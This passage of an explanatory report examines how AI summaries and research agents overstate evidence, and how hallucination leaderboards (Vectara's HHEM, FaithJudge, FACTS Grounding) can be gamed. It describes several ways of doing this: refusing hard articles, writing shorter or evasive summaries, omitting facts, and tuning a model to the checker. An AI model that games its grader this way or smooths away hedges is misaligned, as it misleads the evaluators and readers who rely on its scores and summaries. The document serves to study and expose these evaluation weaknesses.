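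In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to the wording of research findings. They showed 432 people findings in one of three forms: a general claim, a past-tense claim, or a claim hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same findings. Across all the participants, hedged claims were rated 0.14 points less credible than general ones on a five-point scale, and past-tense claims 0.05 points more credible. A rater who rewarded credibility could therefore mark down a summary for a careful "might", but would have no reason to mark it down for an accurate past tense.

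The results changed when the researchers asked which wording would best report a finding. Most people (64%) chose "this study suggests", and only 6% chose the plain general claim. ChatGPT-5 chose the general claim 52% of the time, often with the explanation that it was clearer for non-experts, while DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests". If a model with ChatGPT-5's preference graded summaries during training, it could push a summariser towards claims that most people consider overconfident. The researchers did not train a summariser on either set of preferences.

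Language models may be changing how scientists write. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the frequency of hedging words in machine learning abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, after language models came into use. The timing is consistent with the models removing hedges, but it doesn't show that they did.

### Overconfident conclusions in newer systems

The problem persists in systems newer than those in the 2025 study. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write long reports with citations. The paper calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole does not justify its strength or scope.

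For each conclusion, one language model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches for exceptions, limits and contrary results. The program groups the evidence by topic, and a judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A claim can pass an ordinary support check because each cited document backs part of it, and this procedure can catch such a claim.

Between 22% and 93% of conclusions scored 3 or higher, which the researchers consider materially misleading, depending on the system and the set of questions. OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6 did best, and Gemini Deep Research did worst. These rates may be too high, because a person who scored a sample of the claims agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or above. However, two people also often disagreed with each other.

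One cause was that the systems rarely read the pages they cited. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers therefore had both models write new reports, with and without the full documents, and with and without instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or higher.

| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
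|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Asking models for care helped here, although it had backfired in the 2025 study. The earlier request only told models not to introduce inaccuracies, while the newer instructions directly addressed the strength of claims. The models had also changed, so the comparison can't show how much the wording mattered.

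The improved reports kept their main points. One original report on how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones stated that protection for earlier knowledge "should be soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen". The documents it cited contained evidence that freezing parts of a model also works. The new report, written with those documents and the instructions, recommended protecting earlier knowledge and listed both methods. The judge's score for the claim fell from 4 to 1.

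## Public leaderboards for faithful summaries

A public leaderboard is a published ranking of language models by their scores on the same test, updated as new models are tested. Two prominent ones measure how often models make statements that a supplied text does not support. Vectara runs one of them and sells software for detecting and correcting such statements. Google DeepMind runs the other, and Google sells access to the Gemini models ranked on it.

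### From summaries to a hallucination rate

Vectara launched its leaderboard in 2023. It gives every model the same articles and the same prompt, then scores each summary from 0 to 1 with its own checker, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model). Any score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If a model summarises $A$ of the $N$ articles and HHEM flags $H$ of the summaries, the two main figures are

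$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{H}{A}, \qquad \text{answer rate} = \frac{A}{N}$$

Vectara also publishes the average length of each model's summaries.

Under the current prompt, a summary must use only the passage, make no inferences, keep the passage's tone and be at most 20% of its length, with no minimum. The invented story about the Harwick bridge has 49 words, so its summary can have at most nine. The accurate 37-word paraphrase is too long, but "A council made a decision about a bridge" is short enough, and a support checker should accept it. For a 20,000-word report, one model could write 200 words and another 4,000, and both would be within the limit. None of the three published figures measures whether a model kept the tone.

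A model that can't summarise a passage should reply with a set sentence, and Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate. Suppose one model summarises all 1,000 articles and HHEM flags 60 of the summaries, a rate of 6%. A second model would make the same mistakes, but it refuses 50 of the articles, including 40 whose summaries HHEM would have flagged. HHEM flags 20 of its 950 summaries, so its rate is only 2.1%. Vectara publishes the answer rate to expose this. Its launch chart of the top 25 models left out any with an answer rate below 95%, so the second model, at exactly 95%, would still have qualified.

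The original leaderboard counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal. That rule comes from *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely by Vectara's own researchers.

### Longer articles and reasoning models

The original test had 1,000 articles with a median length of about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. Some were meant to trick models, such as the passages Bao and colleagues mention that combined facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. As models improved, their scores bunched together at the top, so the leaderboard could no longer separate them well.

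In late 2025 Vectara switched its leaderboard to more than 7,700 new articles, which it keeps private. They are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex, including part of a technical manual on how the states of 16 pins control how a device starts up.

Hallucination rates were much higher than before, and they generally rose with the length and complexity of the article. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and was not in the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These figures are now about a year old.

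The order had also changed. In 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked highest among the ten models whose positions on the old leaderboard Bao and colleagues listed. Vectara dropped models it thought few people still used, so a model's absence from the new ranking doesn't mean it did badly.

The models with rates above 10% are all reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Vectara doesn't explain why they did worse. DeepSeek's V3.2 model came near the top while its reasoning model R1 did not, but the comparison is rough because the two also differ in age and training.

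### Why longer summaries have higher rates

Length might explain part of the gap. Suppose two models each make an unsupported statement in 1% of their sentences, and that errors are independent. If the checker catches every error and flags any summary that contains one, the share of summaries it flags is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

where $e$ is the error rate per sentence and $n$ is the number of sentences. A model that writes three sentences would have a hallucination rate of 3.0%, and a model that writes ten would have a rate of 9.6%. The second model appears three times worse, although each of its sentences is just as reliable and its readers learn more.

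The same formula can also convert an error rate per summary into a rate per sentence. If Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had written three sentences per summary and Gemini 3 Pro ten, their published rates of 3.3% and 13.6% would correspond to errors in 1.1% and 1.5% of sentences. Those lengths are invented, but readers can make a similar comparison using the average lengths Vectara reports.

HHEM may not behave like the ideal checker in this example, because it gives one score to the whole summary. One false sentence among nine good ones might not lower the score below 0.5, in which case HHEM would miss an error in a long summary that it would catch in a short one. Models can also learn to write less when they are rewarded for a high support score, as Roit and colleagues' summariser did. A model trained this way would probably rank higher on a leaderboard that scores only support.

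### Human labels where detectors disagree

Bao and colleagues, some of whom work at Vectara, used the old leaderboard's articles to build FaithBench, a set of difficult cases with human labels. They ran five hallucination detectors, including an open version of HHEM, on summaries from ten models, and chose articles where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing unsuitable passages, they had 660 summaries of 66 articles.

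Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the faulty parts of each summary. They labelled clear errors "unwanted" and disputable cases "questionable". An addition that the article didn't support was "benign" if it was true or reasonable and a reader would accept it.

Even the specialists missed errors or disagreed when they worked alone. In the first round, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. They then discussed their differences, though nobody had to change their judgment. Afterward, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.748 on summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly wrong, and 0.58 when the annotators also had to distinguish questionable cases.

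The detectors did little better than guessing. GPT-4 Turbo came first with a balanced accuracy of 57.7%, while Vectara's commercial HHEM-2.1 reached 55.7% and the open version 51.4%. These figures understate how well the detectors work on ordinary summaries, because the test used summaries on which detectors disagreed, so at least one detector was wrong about each. On three other sets of human labels, Tamber and colleagues measured balanced accuracies of 64% to 77% for the open version of HHEM.

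A very low measured hallucination rate limits how many false alarms HHEM can have raised, but not how many errors it can have missed. If HHEM flags only 3.3% of a model's summaries, at most 3.3% of the summaries can be false alarms. But if it raised no false alarms and caught only half of the faulty summaries, the true rate would be 6.6%. The ranking would stay the same if HHEM missed the same share of every model's errors, but it may not miss the same share for each.

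The definition of an error also changes the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only unwanted content counted as an error, but tied for seventh when questionable and benign content counted too, because it often added acceptable background.

### Showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to make the grading more reliable with FaithJudge, a language-model judge. Before grading a summary, it receives other models' summaries of the same article, along with the errors that annotators marked in them and the annotators' references to the source.

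Suppose ten models summarise the Harwick story and annotators have labelled nine of the summaries. In one, they marked "engineer Tom Reed" and pointed to the sentence that names Dana Price. If the tenth summary makes the same swap, the judge's examples already include an explanation of that error. The examples would help less with a new kind of error.

The table gives balanced accuracy on the FaithBench summaries with clear labels, excluding those labeled benign or questionable. This version of the dataset has 75 articles.

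| Grader | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, scoring the whole summary | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o with Google's FACTS prompt | 65.9% |
| o3-mini-high with Google's FACTS prompt | 68.8% |
| o3-mini-high as FaithJudge | 84.0% |

HHEM-2.1-Open helped select these articles, which puts it at a disadvantage. But the last two rows use the same OpenAI model, so the improvement comes from the new prompt and the labelled examples. With more examples, the judge became better at catching faulty summaries but also slightly more likely to flag good ones.

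FaithJudge still missed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content and flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It accepted 50 of the 84 benign cases, which count as unfaithful under the strict rule on support. On FaithJudge's own leaderboard set, where benign and questionable summaries do count as unfaithful, its balanced accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 65.2% for the FACTS prompt.

FaithJudge ranked ten models in an order closer to the human ranking than the old Vectara leaderboard did. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, the old leaderboard ordered 16 differently from the human labels, while FaithJudge ordered 6 differently. Bao and colleagues had described the old ranking as generally close to the human one, but they used fewer articles and combined the annotators' labels differently.

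A measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the judge, even when the judge is given labelled examples. Tamber and colleagues had three models apply the FaithJudge method to the same 511 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash itself flagged 31 of them, o3-mini-high flagged 52 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71, for rates of 6%, 10% and 14%. But the three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, and none ranked itself first.

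FaithJudge's results for reasoning models also differ from Vectara's. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.78% for a later version of DeepSeek-R1, both lower than the 15.85% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. These results don't overturn Vectara's, because FaithJudge uses different sources and covers question answering and descriptions of businesses as well as summaries. But they do suggest that whether reasoning models do worse than others depends on the test.

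People must label several summaries of every article, so the method can't easily extend to thousands of new articles. Tamber and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying the article, and that their leaderboard doesn't measure usefulness.

### Disqualifying evasive answers

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) dealt directly with evasive answers. Its 1,719 examples each contain a document, a request and an instruction to use only that document. Summarising is one of several tasks. The documents average about 2,500 tokens, and the longest is 32,000.

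The scoring has two parts:

1. Language-model judges decide whether the response adequately answers the request. If it doesn't, it is ineligible.
2. Three judges each decide whether the document supports the whole response. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail it.

An ineligible response counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This sentence should pass a check for support, but it gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

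Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 60 are useful and supported, 20 are useful but contain an unsupported claim, and 20 are supported but evasive. With perfect judges, it would score 80% for support alone and 60% on FACTS. Replacing the 20 faulty responses with evasive ones would raise the support score to 100% but leave the FACTS score at 60%.

FaithJudge counts a response as hallucinated if it doesn't meaningfully summarise the article, while Vectara's main leaderboard only excludes refusals.

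The first FACTS judges were lenient. Jacovi and colleagues tested each judge on about 400 human-labeled responses and chose the prompt that worked best for it.

| Judge | Unsupported responses it accepted | Supported responses it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three FACTS judges, agreed with the human labels 87% of the time. A program that accepted every response would have done equally well, because about 87% of the responses were supported. The FACTS score averages the three judges' results, partly because models tend to favour their own answers. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's bias but can't remove a weakness that all three share.

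Google DeepMind (2024) launched the leaderboard with one of its own models, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, in first place at 83.6%. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported results from a second version with better judges, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2, December 2025 | Vectara hallucination rate, late 2025 |
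|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | n/a |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | above 10% |

Higher scores are better in the first column but worse in the second. The margin of error in the first column is about 2 points, so GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are effectively tied. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had the highest average across the four FACTS tests, which also cover images, general knowledge and web search. A model can therefore improve overall while becoming less reliable at keeping to a document.

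### Omissions that the rates don't count

The eligibility test catches answers that say almost nothing, but it doesn't compare a response with a list of important facts. A summary of the Harwick story might report the closure and the engineer's warning but leave out the baker's objection. A judge could still reasonably decide that it answers the request, and it would then get full credit because the source supports every statement.

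*COVERAGE-TRACE*'s definition of the problem explains why checkers overlook it. As *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) puts it, an omitted fact "leaves no output span to verify". Its method works from the source instead. A program replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative, then measures how much less likely a language model finds the same summary:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x')$$

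In this simplified form, $y$ is the summary, $x$ the original source and $x'$ the altered one. If the altered Harwick story has the engineer worrying about floods instead of lorries, a summary that mentions lorries should become much less likely, so $\Delta$ is large. A summary that reports only the council's vote should be about as likely as before, and the small $\Delta$ suggests that it omits the warning. But changing the source's wording can alter the probabilities even when the summary doesn't depend on the altered fact.

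Developers can also ask a judge to look for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compares its clinical-notes prompt, which tells the judge not to flag omissions, with two other versions. One drops that rule, and the other tells the judge to flag any missing diagnosis, medication, allergy or warning sign that matters to the patient's care. Whoever writes the prompt therefore decides whether an omission counts as an error.

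Google's test on images shows how much that decision can affect a ranking. Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each question, then scored responses separately for covering those facts and for avoiding contradictions.

| Model | No contradictions | Covers essential facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
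| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

GPT-5 mini ranks first for avoiding contradictions but last of these four when coverage also counts. The automatic coverage scores correlated only 0.64 with human ones, so small differences mean little. The test also involves questions about images, so summaries of text might not show the same trade-off.

Summaries can leave out the main point of the source, not just a detail. In a September 2026 study, 19 of 20 AI summaries of a video of a crash omitted the collision. This is weak evidence of how often summaries of articles omit the main point, because a model may fail to recognise an event on screen that it would have understood from a written account. But a summary that accurately described only the road, the weather and the cars would still get a perfect support rate, because it would contain no unsupported statements.

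### Whether developers tune to the leaderboards

Developers have a commercial reason to want high scores. Intel, for example, published a testimonial saying that its Neural-Chat-7B model had "set a new benchmark" on Vectara's leaderboard. The testimonial shows that companies use the rankings in marketing, but it doesn't show that Intel trained the model to score well on the leaderboard.

A developer could tune a model to HHEM without much difficulty, by training on its scores or releasing whichever version of the model scores best. People have downloaded the open version of HHEM more than 3.5 million times, according to Tamber and colleagues, and Vectara's customers can use the commercial version. To discourage overfitting, Vectara doesn't publish its leaderboard's articles, and Google keeps 859 of the 1,719 FACTS examples private. This stops a model from memorising the test, but writing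 short, cautious summaries would help its score on any article.

The companies that run the leaderboards also have an interest in the results. Vectara ends the announcement of its new rankings by recommending its detector and corrector to readers who need fewer hallucinations, so high hallucination rates help advertise its products. Google chose the FACTS tasks and judges, and its models led the grounding results in both December 2024 and December 2025. But Google's Gemini models also had the lowest hallucination rates on FaithJudge, which used an OpenAI model as the judge, and on Vectara's new leaderboard at launch, so Google's control of its own test is probably not the only reason for its lead.

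A model may score well because it is more faithful, because it writes less, or because it has learned what the checker accepts, so a high score alone doesn't show whether the developer tuned it to the test. A much higher score on the public FACTS examples than on the private ones would suggest that the model had learned the public examples. Tuning to the checker would be harder to detect, but one sign would be a hallucination rate that fell between versions of a model while its summaries became shorter and people found more omissions in them.
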